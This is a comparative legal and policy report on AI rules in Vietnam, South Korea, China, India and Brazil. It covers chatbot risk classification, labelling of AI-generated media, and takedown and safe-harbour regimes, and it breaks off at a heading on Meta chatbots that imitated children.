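In Vietnam, what a provider must do before launch depends on the risk tier it assigns to its system. The tiers are high, for systems that could seriously harm people's lives, health or rights, the public interest or national security; medium, for systems that could mislead people who don't know they are dealing with AI; and low. Decree 142/2026, in force since 1 May 2026, sets out the procedure. VCI Legal stresses in *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026) that the provider is legally responsible for classifying the system correctly.

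Only high-risk systems need a conformity assessment, which is a documented check that the system meets the law's requirements. The provider prepares technical documents, has the system assessed before launch and publishes the result on a national AI portal. It must repeat the assessment after a significant change or an incident. According to Rajah & Tann, the prime minister will list the systems that need a certificate from a recognised assessment body, and providers of other high-risk systems can assess themselves.

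Providers of medium-risk systems need only notify the Ministry of Science and Technology through the portal. Regulators monitor the systems through reports, sample checks or independent assessments. They can ask how a system works and what data it mainly uses, but they cannot ask for its source code.

The decree took effect before everything it relied on was ready. On 12 May 2026, VCI Legal reported that the portal was not yet running, the government was still consulting on the list of high-risk systems, and it was unclear which organisations were licensed to assess them. At that point, a provider could be required to notify the ministry but have no official website for doing so.

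An ordinary chatbot falls into either the low or the medium tier. The law requires every system that talks to people to make clear that it is AI. If a chatbot does this well, the provider could argue that it is low-risk because its users are not confused. But the medium tier also covers confusion about AI-generated content, and a user might copy a chatbot's answer into an email that someone else takes for human writing. A cautious provider would therefore classify the chatbot as medium-risk and notify the ministry. A provider that is unsure must ask the authorities for guidance.

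### South Korea's self-assessment

South Korea has no general approval or registration for chatbots. Under the AI Basic Act, the operator must decide before launch whether its system is high-impact and keep a record of how it decided. According to Eichen, a system is high-impact under the ministry's guidelines if it operates in one of the areas that the act lists, such as health care, transport, hiring or loans, and could significantly affect someone's life, safety or fundamental rights.

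A human decision-maker often changes the answer to the second question. A system is usually not high-impact if a bank employee with real authority studies the chatbot's recommendation and then decides on the loan, but it probably is if the employee approves whatever the chatbot recommends. An operator that is unsure can ask the science ministry to confirm the classification, although the ministry's answer does not bind a court.

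A high-impact system needs a risk management plan, human supervision, a way to explain its outputs and measures to protect users. Its operator must also keep documents for five years. A general-purpose chatbot that drafts letters and suggests recipes is not high-impact, but it is still generative AI, so its operator must tell users in advance that they will be dealing with AI. If the operator offers the same chatbot to clinics for choosing treatments, it must test again whether the chatbot is high-impact.

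Large foreign companies without an address in South Korea must also appoint a domestic representative. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists three thresholds, of which a company need meet only one: total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year, AI service revenue of 10 billion won (about $6.6 million), or an average of one million daily users in South Korea over three months. A smaller company may need a representative if the ministry has fined it for ignoring an order to suspend or correct its service.

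### One company in three countries

Suppose a company with twelve employees has built Lotus, a general-purpose chatbot that answers only in text and runs on models rented from larger firms. The company sets up a subsidiary in Shanghai and serves Vietnam and South Korea from Singapore. It expects about 30,000 users in each country.

In China, before its first user arrives, the company must:

1. choose a model that the CAC has already registered,
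2. record Lotus with Shanghai's internet office,
3. prepare the algorithm filing, due within ten working days of launch,
4. display the model's name and number in the app or on its product page.

If it trained its own model instead, it would have to assemble the full file for national registration, including the test questions and keyword list.

In Vietnam, it must:

1. classify Lotus and keep documents that support the classification,
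2. notify the ministry through the portal if it chooses the medium tier,
3. make sure users can tell that Lotus is AI.

In South Korea, it must:

1. run the two-question test and write down the result,
2. prepare a notice that tells users in advance that the service uses AI, preferably in Korean,
3. mark the answers as AI-generated, for which a notice in the chat window is enough while the text stays inside the app.

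It needs no representative in Seoul because it is far below all three thresholds.

If the company adds Mai, a character who remembers the user's day and asks about it every evening, Lotus becomes a companion chatbot under China's rules. The company then has to write a safety assessment and send it to the Shanghai office before releasing the feature. App store operators will ask about the assessment. Vietnam has no separate tier for companion chatbots, but a character designed to feel like a friend makes the low-risk classification harder to defend. South Korea's list of high-impact areas does not include companionship, so the company's answer there would probably stay the same.

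### Do checks before launch catch harm early?

The case for checking chatbots before launch is clearest for users who threaten suicide. Requiring a provider to describe its emergency procedure in advance means it must at least have one, which it might otherwise not write until after the first death.

In two earlier cases in China, companies or regulators acted on sexual content in companion apps only after people were already using them. Sixth Tone reports that the developer MiniMax withdrew its app Glow from several app stores in April 2023 because of pornographic content. Its product manager said that 80% of users had suggestive or explicit conversations with their companions. In June 2025, Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the company behind another app, Zhumengdao, over sexual content that harmed minors.

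But the Zhumengdao case is also evidence against early checks, because China's generative AI measures had been in force for almost two years by then and did not prevent the harm. The questions in the companion assessment are better, but it is less than five months old and its effect on users is still unknown.

马宇菲 (2026), in *拟人化互动服务的技术标准与法律法规如何衔接*, explains that general tests miss this kind of harm because it builds up through a companion's personality, its memory of the user and the timing of its replies, which a reviewer who reads one answer at a time will not see. For example, "I missed you today" would pass a content test, but it could be harmful if sent every night for three months to a lonely teenager who has stopped seeing friends. 马 also points out that a legal duty such as not pleasing users excessively is hard to turn into a metric. 董 and 汪 (2026) want regulators to add a risk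 test in advance and to consider users' mental state when deciding who needs special protection. The test would still need to simulate months of conversation.

### Large firms, censorship and services from abroad

Some companies have warned that rigid rules for AI companions would hold back innovation, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026). Paperwork is a greater burden for a company of twelve people than for ByteDance, which has lawyers and could send Doubao's users to its separate companion app. Huang also expects compliance costs to rise in the short term and drive some low-quality services out of the market.

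The evidence that these costs entrench large firms is mixed. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* reports 55,000 new generative AI companies in those six months, so the rules have not scared founders away from the industry as a whole. That figure does not show how many of them run public chatbots or will survive. Sixth Tone found that several smaller chatbots gained users after Doubao and Qwen closed their companion features. Compliance may not have been the only reason for the closures. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) quotes the industry observer Liu Dingding, who thinks the companies also wanted to spend less on a feature with limited commercial prospects.

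China's easier route for apps built on registered models helps small companies launch, but it also makes them dependent on the firms that own those models. Any entrenchment is likely to be strongest among the model owners.

The censorship objection is much harder to answer. The same article of the companion rules that forbids content encouraging suicide also forbids content that violates "core socialist values" or promotes "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for accounts of history that challenge its own. Training data must conform to those values as well. The standards committee's 2024 tests include questions about China's political system that a chatbot should not refuse, so a provider has to make its product give acceptable answers and cannot pass by having it avoid politics altogether.

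Safety checks can leave out political content. The conformity assessment in Vietnam's AI law covers risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, transparency and incidents, but not political speech, which Vietnam restricts through other laws. China could drop the political questions from its checks and keep those about suicidal users and children, but its regulators have shown no sign of wanting to.

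Services run from abroad are a more practical weakness. Foreign companies can use China's system. 第一财经 (2026) listed Apple Intelligence among the services newly registered in Shanghai in July, and the same outlet reported in November that the registration had expanded to tablets and laptops. Apple has a strong reason to comply because it sells devices in China, while a small companion website in another country has much less reason to do so.

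Latham & Watkins doubt that China's companion rules apply to such a website. In *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, 贾 and 龙 (2026) thought the December 2025 draft might cover services offered from abroad, because it referred to the public in China without limiting where the provider was. The final text kept that reference.

South Korea's act covers foreign services, but its domestic representative rule is aimed at large companies. A foreign companion app with 50,000 Korean users and modest revenue has to follow the act, but the ministry may have no one in the country to contact when something goes wrong.

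## Labels on AI-generated media

Even if a service was assessed for safety before launch, viewers need a label to tell them that a clip made with it is synthetic. China, South Korea, India and Vietnam have binding labeling rules. The rules differ on which content needs a label, who must add it, and whether a label that only software can read is enough.

### How labels work and how they come off

Some visible labels are part of the picture or sound. Others are notices that a platform shows beside a post, and these are lost when someone downloads the clip and shares it.

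China's technical standard sets detailed requirements for labels inside the content. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, which translates the standard, says that mandatory national standards like this one carry almost the same authority as law. The label on an image must contain "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and a word for "generated" or "synthesised". It must sit at an edge or corner, in letters whose height is at least 5% of the image's shortest side. A video must show the same label on its opening frame for at least two seconds. Audio must include either a spoken announcement or the rhythm short, long, short, short, which is Morse code for "AI".

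Suppose the Hanoi travel agency's thirty-second advertisement is a vertical video, 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high. The label's letters must then be at least 54 pixels high. If the label lasts only the minimum two seconds, anyone can remove it by trimming the start of the clip. If it runs along the bottom edge for the whole clip, cropping 80 pixels, about 4% of the height, could remove it, and few viewers would notice. A label across the singer's chest would be much harder to crop out, but it would spoil the picture.

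An embedded label is usually stored in the file's metadata, the descriptive information saved with the picture or sound. In China, the label is a short string of text in a field called "AIGC". It contains the provider's name, the content's reference number, and a code for how certain it is that the content is synthetic.

Metadata is easy to lose by accident. Most platforms re-compress uploaded videos into smaller files, which removes the AIGC field unless the platform copies it across. A screenshot is also a new file, so it keeps any label that was visible on the screen but loses the original metadata. Cropping can remove metadata too, depending on the editing program.

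People can also forge metadata, as Tech Policy Press points out. Someone could copy an AIGC field into a genuine photograph of an official taking a bribe, and platforms might then label the photograph as AI-generated. The Chinese standard reserves space in the field for a security code that would expose such tampering, but providers don't have to use it. Content Credentials, an open standard from an industry coalition called C2PA, adds a cryptographic signature that lets software detect changes to the record but doesn't prevent anyone from deleting it entirely.

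A watermark is more durable because it is a pattern of tiny changes in the pixels or sound. It can survive compression and often a screenshot, although heavy editing may destroy it. Only software designed to detect its pattern can find it. China encourages providers to add watermarks but does not require them.

### China's three levels of certainty

China's 2022 rules on deep synthesis introduced both types of label, according to OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*. The 2025 labelling measures explain how to apply them. Providers must embed metadata, and must also add a visible label if the service could confuse the public, for example by imitating voices or swapping faces. The standard's list of typical cases includes music creation and all kinds of image generation, so few public services could safely omit the visible label.

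Under article 9, a user can ask for a copy without a visible label. The provider may supply it if the service agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling, and it must keep a log for at least six months. This allows a film studio to get a clean shot for a longer scene, but a fraudster willing to be logged could also use it, and the provider may delete the log after six months.

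When somebody posts the file, the platform must check its metadata and choose between three notices, as the translation on AGORA sets out:

1. If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the notice says that it is.
2. If the metadata is missing but the user declares the content to be AI-generated, the notice says that it might be.
3. If there is neither metadata nor a declaration but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, the notice says that the content is suspected of being AI-generated.

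In each case the platform adds its own name or code and a reference number to the metadata, so the file records who distributed it as well as who made it.

The travel advertisement could receive any of the three notices, depending on how it reached the platform. Oddly, a user who admits to making a clip with AI gets only a "might be" notice, presumably because the platform cannot confirm it. The "suspected" notice depends entirely on detection software, but the measures set no accuracy standard for that software and give users no procedure for contesting the notice. A photographer whose real picture was flagged because it looked too smooth would have to rely on the platform's ordinary complaints system.

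Nobody may maliciously delete, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so. The word "maliciously" probably exempts someone who loses the metadata by taking a screenshot.

In an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, an official named Yu presents labelling as a response to the use of AI to fabricate and spread false information.

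### South Korea's stricter rule for realistic content

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires operators of generative AI to label its output. Cooley explains that operators must also give clear notice when sound, images or video are hard to distinguish from content made by people. The label on such realistic content must be visible or audible.

For other output, such as an obvious cartoon, the act's enforcement decree also allows a machine-readable label, as long as the operator tells the user at least once, in words or sound, that AI made it. A comic-drawing app could put an invisible watermark in each picture and show a message when the user downloads it. Readers who later see the comic elsewhere might never learn that AI drew it.

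The act is more flexible about art, and lets the operator of a service that produces a realistic but creative work give notice in a way that does not interfere with showing or enjoying the work. The decree exempts services whose name or interface makes the use of AI obvious, and AI that a company uses only for its own internal work.

The act places no duties on ordinary users. A video generator's operator violates it by omitting the visible label from a clip, but a YouTuber who crops the label off does not, even though viewers are equally misled in both cases.

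The penalties are also limited. According to Cooley, the offences that carry fines of up to 30 million won (about $21,000) include failing to notify users about the use of AI and disobeying a corrective order. Cooley does not list a missing label, so the ministry could apparently fine an operator for one only if the operator refused an order to add it. The ministry is also holding back most fines for now.

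### India's definition, declaration and check

India's rules cover "synthetically generated information", which means audio or visual content created or altered with a computer that shows a person or event in a way people are likely to take for real. Khaitan & Co's *Meity Notifies The IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026) notes that the definition does not depend on AI. It covers a convincing fake made by hand in ordinary editing software, but not an AI-generated cartoon dragon.

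After consultation, the ministry narrowed its October 2025 draft by excluding text and exempting routine editing, documents and teaching materials that do not create a false record, and tools that improve accessibility or translate content. According to LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?*, phone photos automatically retouched by the camera app and special effects in films also need no label. India TV (2026) reported that the ministry gave similar assurances about educational content.

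The ministry also dropped a rule that the label must cover at least 10% of the picture or, for audio, the first 10% of its length. The travel advertisement would have needed a strip 192 pixels high across the full width of the screen. On a one-hour podcast, the disclosure would have applied to the first six minutes. The final rules require only a prominent label on visual content and a disclosure before audio content.

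Intermediaries that offer tools for making or altering synthetic content are one of two groups of companies with labelling duties. They must label the content and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. They must not let users remove the label or the metadata. According to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), the government told parliament in July 2026 that whether a generative AI service counts as an intermediary depends on what it does. The provider of a video generator therefore cannot be certain whether it counts as an intermediary until an authority or court has examined its product.

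The other group is social media platforms with more than 5 million registered users in India. Before a post goes live, the platform must ask the user whether it is synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and add a label if it is. These steps have to be reasonable and proportionate (SCC Online, 2026). A platform that knowingly allows unlabelled synthetic content can lose its safe harbour.

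A labeled clip can still be unlawful. Intermediaries that offer such tools must block content that falsely depicts a real person or event in a deceptive way, even though the definition covers realistic depictions of people and events. A prominently labeled advertisement is probably lawful if the singer has approved it, but if the singer never agreed, it is unclear whether the label would keep the clip from counting as deceptive.

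The ministry may soon tighten the standard. On 21 April 2026 it proposed that visual labels stay on screen throughout the content, according to ThePrint's *Govt pitches continuous on-screen label for AI-generated content, extends public feedback deadline* (2026). Trimming the opening seconds would then no longer remove the label, although cropping still could. The proposal is part of a larger package of amendments, and in August an official said the ministry might adopt a different part separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). The continuous label was apparently still a draft on 6 December 2026.

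### Vietnam's test of likely confusion

Vietnam's Decree 142/2026 requires deployers to disclose AI-generated or AI-edited content that could cause confusion about whether events or persons are real, or about where the content came from, according to Vietnam Law Magazine's *Mandatory labels required for AI-generated content*. The specific duty to label covers audio, images and video that imitate a real person's face or voice or recreate real events convincingly. The country's AI law also requires providers to put a machine-readable mark in the audio, images and video that their systems generate.

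The label must be easy to recognise, and people must see or hear it by the time they open the content. Deployers can put it on the content itself, in a caption, on the platform's interface or in a spoken announcement.

Technical edits that improve quality without changing the content's nature or context are exempt. The exemption also covers text that a person has run through AI for spelling, grammar, summarising, paraphrasing or translation, as long as the meaning stays the same. Content that stays inside an organisation or a controlled research setting needs no label either.

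Films, performances and other creative works must also carry the notice, but it can appear in the opening sequence, the end credits or the accompanying materials. The end credits are an odd place for it, since the general rule is that people should know from the start. A cinema audience could watch a synthetic version of a dead actor for two hours before finding out. This hardly matters in an obviously fantastical film, but viewers of a realistic drama about a recent war could believe for most of the film that an invented scene was archive footage.

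The decree also covers media that more than one party works on. If a studio in Da Nang generates the singer and the Hanoi agency edits and publishes the advertisement, the studio must tell the agency what it made with AI, and the agency must inform the public. Because the agency's duty depends on the information it receives, the decree should protect it if the studio lies.

| | China | South Korea | India | Vietnam |
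|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | All output of generative AI, with a stricter rule for realistic sound, images and video | Realistic audio and visual content, but not text | Content that could cause confusion about events, persons or origin |
| Who must label | Provider, person posting and platform | AI business operator | Intermediaries offering synthetic media tools, and large social platforms | Deployer, with an embedded mark from the provider |
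| Label type | Embedded in files, plus visible where the public could be confused | Visible or audible for realistic content; embedded label plus one notice allowed for the rest | Visible or audible, plus embedded where feasible | Visible or audible to the public, plus embedded |
| Main exemptions | Visible label left off at a user's request, with a log kept | Ordinary users, obvious AI services, internal use | Routine editing, documents and teaching materials, accessibility tools | Technical edits, correction or translation of text, internal use, research |
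| Creative works | No special rule | Notice must not spoil the work | Film effects need no label | Notice may appear in the credits |

The four systems differ most on text. If an AI-operated news site published a made-up, text-only report of a bank collapse, China would require the provider of the writing tool to mark the text and the site to declare that it is AI-generated. Vietnam would require disclosure because readers could believe the event was real. In South Korea, the duty would fall on the company that offers the writing tool, and the site would probably count only as a user. India's labelling rules would not apply, although the report could cause a run on the bank as easily as a fake video could.

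### Elections in Brazil and South Korea

Since February 2024, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court, which runs the country's elections, has required anyone who uses AI to create or alter images or sounds in campaign material to say so prominently and name the technology. An audio advertisement must begin with the notice, a picture needs a visible label and an audio description, and a video needs both the spoken and the visible notice. The rules exempt logos, adjustments to picture or sound quality, and ordinary montages of a candidate with supporters.

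The court banned deepfakes in campaigns, with or without a label. Campaigns may not use synthetic audio or video to create or change the image or voice of a living, dead or fictitious person to help or harm a candidate, regardless of consent. A party could not show a dead president endorsing its candidate, even with the family's permission and a large label. The word "fictitious" may cover an invented AI presenter who reads out a candidate's promises. A candidate who breaks the ban risks losing their registration or, if elected, their seat.

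For 2026, the court added a blackout from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, during which nobody could publish new synthetic content that showed a candidate or public figure, even with a label. Under any labelling system, a fake released the night before an election can reach millions of voters before anyone has checked it, and the blackout addresses this weakness. The first round, on 4 October 2026, was the first presidential vote under the labelling duty and the deepfake ban.

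South Korea's Public Official Election Act forbids anyone to make or share realistic deepfakes for campaigning in the 90 days before an election. Before then, people may use them if they label them. For the local elections of 3 June 2026, the ban began on 5 March. Unlike the AI Basic Act, the ban applies to ordinary users, who face up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won.

### Can platforms find the content they must label?

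The rules in China and India depend on platforms recognising synthetic content when its metadata is missing. Two tests in 2025 suggest that large platforms were bad at this. For *Tech platforms promised to label AI content. They're not delivering.* (2025), the publication Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and only about 30% were labelled correctly. Google and Meta often failed to label content made with their own tools.

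Schaul (2025) ran a smaller test for the Washington Post, described in *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps. Only one told users it wasn't real.* The video came from OpenAI's Sora and carried Content Credentials, so a platform only had to read the metadata to identify it as synthetic. Only YouTube disclosed this to users, in the video's description, where few viewers would look.

Both tests measured what these companies did mostly by choice, before India's rules took effect. Platforms may do better now that their safe harbour in India depends on it. But the results cast some doubt on the argument a senior official at India's IT ministry made in February 2026, quoted by LexisNexis, that large platforms have sophisticated detection tools and that the rules only require the detection they already perform.

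During the consultation on the draft, the human rights organisation WITNESS (2025), which helps people use video as evidence, asked the ministry to withdraw the duty to verify users' declarations because "AI detection is not an exact science". The ministry kept the duty. In *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation*, WITNESS welcomes the narrower definition and the end of the 10% label but finds serious problems in the final text. Detection tools give inconsistent results across file types and contexts, so a platform could mark real footage of police violence as synthetic and let a well-made deepfake pass. The person who filmed the real footage would have no right under the rules to a notice or an appeal.

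Tech Policy Press describes an authentic photograph of a protest in Tehran that someone had altered with an editing tool. People then used AI detection results to discredit the protesters. A record of what the tool had changed would have let others verify the original photograph.

India's metadata would not have supplied such a record. WITNESS objects that the unique identifier points to the intermediary's system and does not describe what the AI did. An interview that a journalist subtitled with AI could end up with the same kind of mark as one that a journalist invented with AI. The rules also don't require an open standard such as Content Credentials, so one platform may be unable to read another's metadata. The official told reporters that the ministry did not want to endorse any single effort. That is a fair reason not to name C2PA in a regulation, but the ministry could have required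 platforms to use a common standard and let them choose it. WITNESS points to California's law, which does roughly that.

WITNESS also argues that developers of AI models have no matching duty to mark content when they create it. This claim may be too strong, because the rules cover intermediaries that offer creation tools. However, a developer can dispute whether it is an intermediary. China avoids this dispute by placing the duty directly on providers of generation services.

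Privacy is the hardest objection to answer. Nothing in the Indian rules prevents the government from making platforms link identifiers to individual accounts, according to WITNESS, and a platform may reveal a user's identity to a private person who complains as a victim. In official answers reproduced in Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, the ministry says that disclosure must follow "due process and legal requirements". But these answers are guidance, and the rules do not require a court order. An activist who posts AI-blurred footage of a crime has good reason to want that protection in the rules.

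The government's main reason for the rules is that people should know when media is not authentic. In August 2026 the minister Jitin Prasada told parliament that labels and traceable metadata help users identify synthetic material and prevent deception, as IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026) reported. Prasada also listed public research projects on deepfake detection, including a system for detecting cloned voices in real time. Better detection tools would weaken WITNESS's main objection, but they would not give users a right of appeal.

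### What labels do to belief

Even a correctly applied label helps only if it changes what people think. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument about a policy, such as whether colleges should pay their athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages shifted opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change that effect, although almost everyone who saw one believed it.

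That result makes sense for arguments, since the strength of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it. But the force of a video depends on whether the event happened, so a label should help more when the video is fake.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether warnings reduce the influence of deepfakes in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants, people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some first read a warning that the video was fake. The confession still influenced their judgement of the person's guilt, even among participants who said they believed the warning. The experiments were small, and a confession is unusually direct evidence. A small label in the corner of a video would probably do less than a warning shown beforehand.

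Labels can also make readers doubt accurate content. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made headlines seem less accurate and made people less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false. The effect was a third as large as that of a "false" label. Many participants assumed that AI had written the whole article without human supervision. A Vietnamese newspaper that uses AI only to translate accurate reports benefits from its exemption, because a label could reduce readers' trust without making them better informed.

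These experiments support labels that describe what AI did, such as "voice cloned with the singer's consent" or "scene never took place". None of the four countries requires that much detail. The experiments also suggest that a label does little to help someone falsely shown confessing to a crime, and that taking the video down would help more.

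## Orders to remove content and block services

Removing a fake confession can protect the person in it better than labeling it, but only if the platform acts before most viewers have seen it. Governments have therefore given platforms less time to respond. When the problem is the AI service itself, a few governments have blocked it entirely.

### How safe harbour works

A video platform cannot check every clip for defamation before it goes online, so many countries do not hold it liable for a user's unlawful post that it knew nothing about. The platform usually loses this safe harbour for a post if it learns of the problem and fails to act. A removal order gives the platform that knowledge. Countries differ on whether a victim's complaint is enough or notice must come from an official or a judge.

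When a platform loses safe harbour, a victim can sue it over the post or a prosecutor can charge it, but either must still prove a case under some other law. A platform earns almost nothing from a single post and could lose a lawsuit over it, so it has little reason to contest an order to remove it. When an order is wrong, most of the harm falls on the person who posted the content.

### Who can order a removal in India

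One of India's two routes for restricting content is section 69A of the Information Technology Act, which lets the central government order a platform to block content on narrow grounds such as sovereignty and public order. The Supreme Court upheld this power in 2015. *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) explains that the judges relied on the power's safeguards, which include written reasons and a chance for the affected speaker to be heard.

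The newer method uses section 79(3)(b), part of the safe harbour provision. An authorised official notifies the platform that a post is unlawful, and the platform loses its protection if it leaves the post up. The notice can be based on any law, and the speaker has no right to a hearing beforehand. Since 2024, agencies have sent these notices through a government website called Sahyog.

The *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* from India's IT ministry (MeitY) limit who can send removal notices. Since the rules took effect on 15 November 2025, only an authorised officer can send one, apart from a court. The officer must be at least a joint secretary, or a director where no joint secretary has been appointed. A police officer must be at least a deputy inspector general. The notice has to name the law, describe the unlawful act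 and give the exact address of the post. A more senior official must review all notices once a month, although by then a post about an election or a protest may have lost its audience.

Police may not always follow these limits. In *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* (Singh, 2026), the journalist Sachin Gupta says that two notices sent to X about his posts came from inspectors, who rank well below a deputy inspector general. He also says that senior officers in both districts knew nothing about the notices.

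### From 36 hours to three

The February 2026 amendment shortened the deadlines but did not change the list of authorised officials, according to MeitY's *IT Act & Rules* (2026), a set of official answers, and Freshfields.

| What starts the clock | Earlier limit | Limit since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Court order or official notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Complaint about nudity, sexual acts or impersonation, including morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
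| Complaint seeking removal of certain other prohibited content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other user complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

Indian platforms have two hours to act on a complaint of impersonation from the person impersonated, and three hours to act on a notice from a police officer of sufficient rank. The singer in the Hanoi agency's advertisement could therefore complain directly to an Indian platform that carried the clip, without going to the police or a court. If an officer sent a notice at 2 a.m. about an AI-written report of a bank collapse, the platform would have until 5 a.m. to act. The removal rules cover text, unlike the labelling duties described in the previous section.

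A platform can lose its safe harbour by missing a deadline or, if it is a large social network, by knowingly allowing synthetic content that breaks the rules. It does not face this risk for removing too much. According to MeitY, a platform keeps its safe harbour when it removes content in compliance with the rules, including when it uses automated tools.

A parliamentary committee found in March 2026 that officials had not acted against any platform, despite documented delays in compliance, according to ThePrint's *No platform’s ever lost safe harbour despite cases of delayed compliance* (2026). The home affairs ministry told the committee that it dealt with slow platforms by contacting their representatives and calling meetings.

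### Orders, copies and lawful posts

Between March and July 2026, Indian authorities sent platforms about 298,000 web addresses for removal, more than 82% of them from state governments, according to official figures in Business Today's *India seeks takedown of nearly 3 lakh social media posts* (2026). The government did not publish how many of those posts were AI-generated, so the figures cannot be used to judge how well the removal system handles deepfakes.

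Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months, a much larger rise than official requests can explain. The company attributes it to another part of the February amendment, which requires large platforms to find and remove "exactly identical" copies of content that an authority has already had taken down. *What is Modi’s automated takedown law* (Vengattil and Kalra, 2026) reports that the rule also requires "appropriate human oversight" and regular reviews of the software for accuracy and bias.

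Copy detection makes sense for deepfakes, because a victim who has one copy removed may soon find many more. But if an officer wrongly treats a cartoon as unlawful, the software can remove it from every account that shared it, and the monthly review of notices may not catch the mistake for weeks.

The software also appears to remove posts that are not copies. The youth wing of the Congress party, India's main opposition, listed birthday greetings, a wedding invitation and a tribute that Meta had made unavailable in India between 29 September and 23 November. According to its court petition, the posts had only the name or photograph of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi in common. The software may be matching photographs that also appeared in removed posts, even when the message around them is lawful. Meta calls the system an "unprecedented" technical effort that it is still refining.

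Other cases involve journalism and satire. Sinha reports that Instagram restricted the cartoonist Satish Acharya's account from September to October and took down videos by the legal news site LiveLaw about Supreme Court proceedings. The film critic Prashanth Rangaswamy told Surya (2026), in *Delimitation bill posts to book cover*, that X had restricted a satirical post about a political party within hours, after a request from the IT ministry. Raman Kumar, an Instagram user in Delhi whose video about quotas for women from disadvantaged castes and tribes was restricted, did not learn who had ordered the restriction or why, and had no way to appeal.

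Accounts differ on how much human review remains. Iyer (2026), in *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns*, cites reports that Meta connected its systems directly to Sahyog, so that removals go through without an employee seeing them. In August, the government's fact-checking unit called an article about automated blocking at Meta misleading, according to News On AIR's *Govt debunks article claiming content blocks surged during Delhi protests* (2026). Meta's figures have since confirmed that it removes copies automatically, but they do not show whether staff read the original notices.

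### The court challenges

X brought the first major case against Sahyog and lost in the Karnataka High Court in September 2025. It appealed, while the comedian Kunal Kamra and the lawyer Haresh Jagtiani challenged the website in the Bombay High Court. In August 2026 the Supreme Court halted four such cases in the two high courts because the government wants the Supreme Court to hear them all, according to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. The main question is whether section 79(3)(b) allows officials to order removals without the safeguards of section 69A. The notices continue in the meantime.

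Two newer cases in the Delhi High Court challenge the rule on identical copies. LiveLaw filed one, and the Youth Congress filed the other on 25 November. Meta opposed the Youth Congress case on 3 December, arguing that the party should first have complained to the company's grievance officer (Hindustan Times, *Youth Congress should approach grievance officer over Rahul Gandhi-related posts*, 2026). The next hearing is on 18 January 2027, shortly before state elections in which the party expects to campaign on Facebook and Instagram.

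### Brazil's Supreme Court and the platforms

Until June 2025, platforms in Brazil had a much stronger safe harbour. Article 19 of the Marco Civil da Internet, the country's 2014 internet law, made a platform liable for a user's post only if it had disobeyed a court order to remove it. The main exception, in article 21, covered nude or sexual images published without consent, for which a platform could be liable if it didn't remove them after the victim notified it.

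On 26 June 2025 the Supreme Federal Court ruled by eight votes to three that article 19 was partly unconstitutional because it protected fundamental rights and democracy too weakly. Until Congress passes a new law, the court's own rules apply to events after the judgment.

A valid notice alone can now make a platform liable for the harm if it leaves the content up. This applies to crimes and other unlawful acts in general, and to accounts reported as fake. The judgment does not set a deadline in hours for removal.

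Brazil still requires a court order before a platform can be held liable for crimes against honour, the Brazilian term for defamation and insult. A platform may remove such a post after a complaint, but it does not have to. Without this exception, politicians and businesses could threaten platforms into deleting accurate but embarrassing stories about them. The court-order rule also still applies to email, closed video meetings and private messages between people.

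The court also ruled that once a judge has found a statement unlawful, social networks must remove identical posts when notified, without a new order for each one. Unlike India's rule, which starts with an official's opinion, this one requires a court decision first, so a mistaken police notice could not set off a nationwide search for copies.

For paid advertisements and boosted posts, the court presumes that the platform is liable even if nobody has complained. The platform can escape liability by proving that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time. This makes sense because a platform paid to promote a post has had an opportunity to check it. The same presumption applies to artificial distribution networks, for which the court gives "chatbots or robots" as examples. Here the words refer to automated accounts that spread content, not to AI assistants that people talk to.

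If the Hanoi agency posted its fake singer in Brazil as an ordinary video, the real singer would have to notify the platform before it could be liable. If the agency paid to promote the video, the platform could be liable without being notified.

Platforms also have a duty of care for the most serious content, including terrorism, incitement to suicide and sexual crimes against children. They must act against it without waiting for a notice, but they are liable only for a systemic failure, such as having no adequate way to detect it, and not for a single missed post. If a platform wrongly removes a post, the user can ask a court to restore it, but the platform owes no compensation. Brazil therefore has part of the same imbalance as India, because a platform still risks more by keeping a doubtful post than by deleting it.

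### The demand to Meta over chatbots that imitated children

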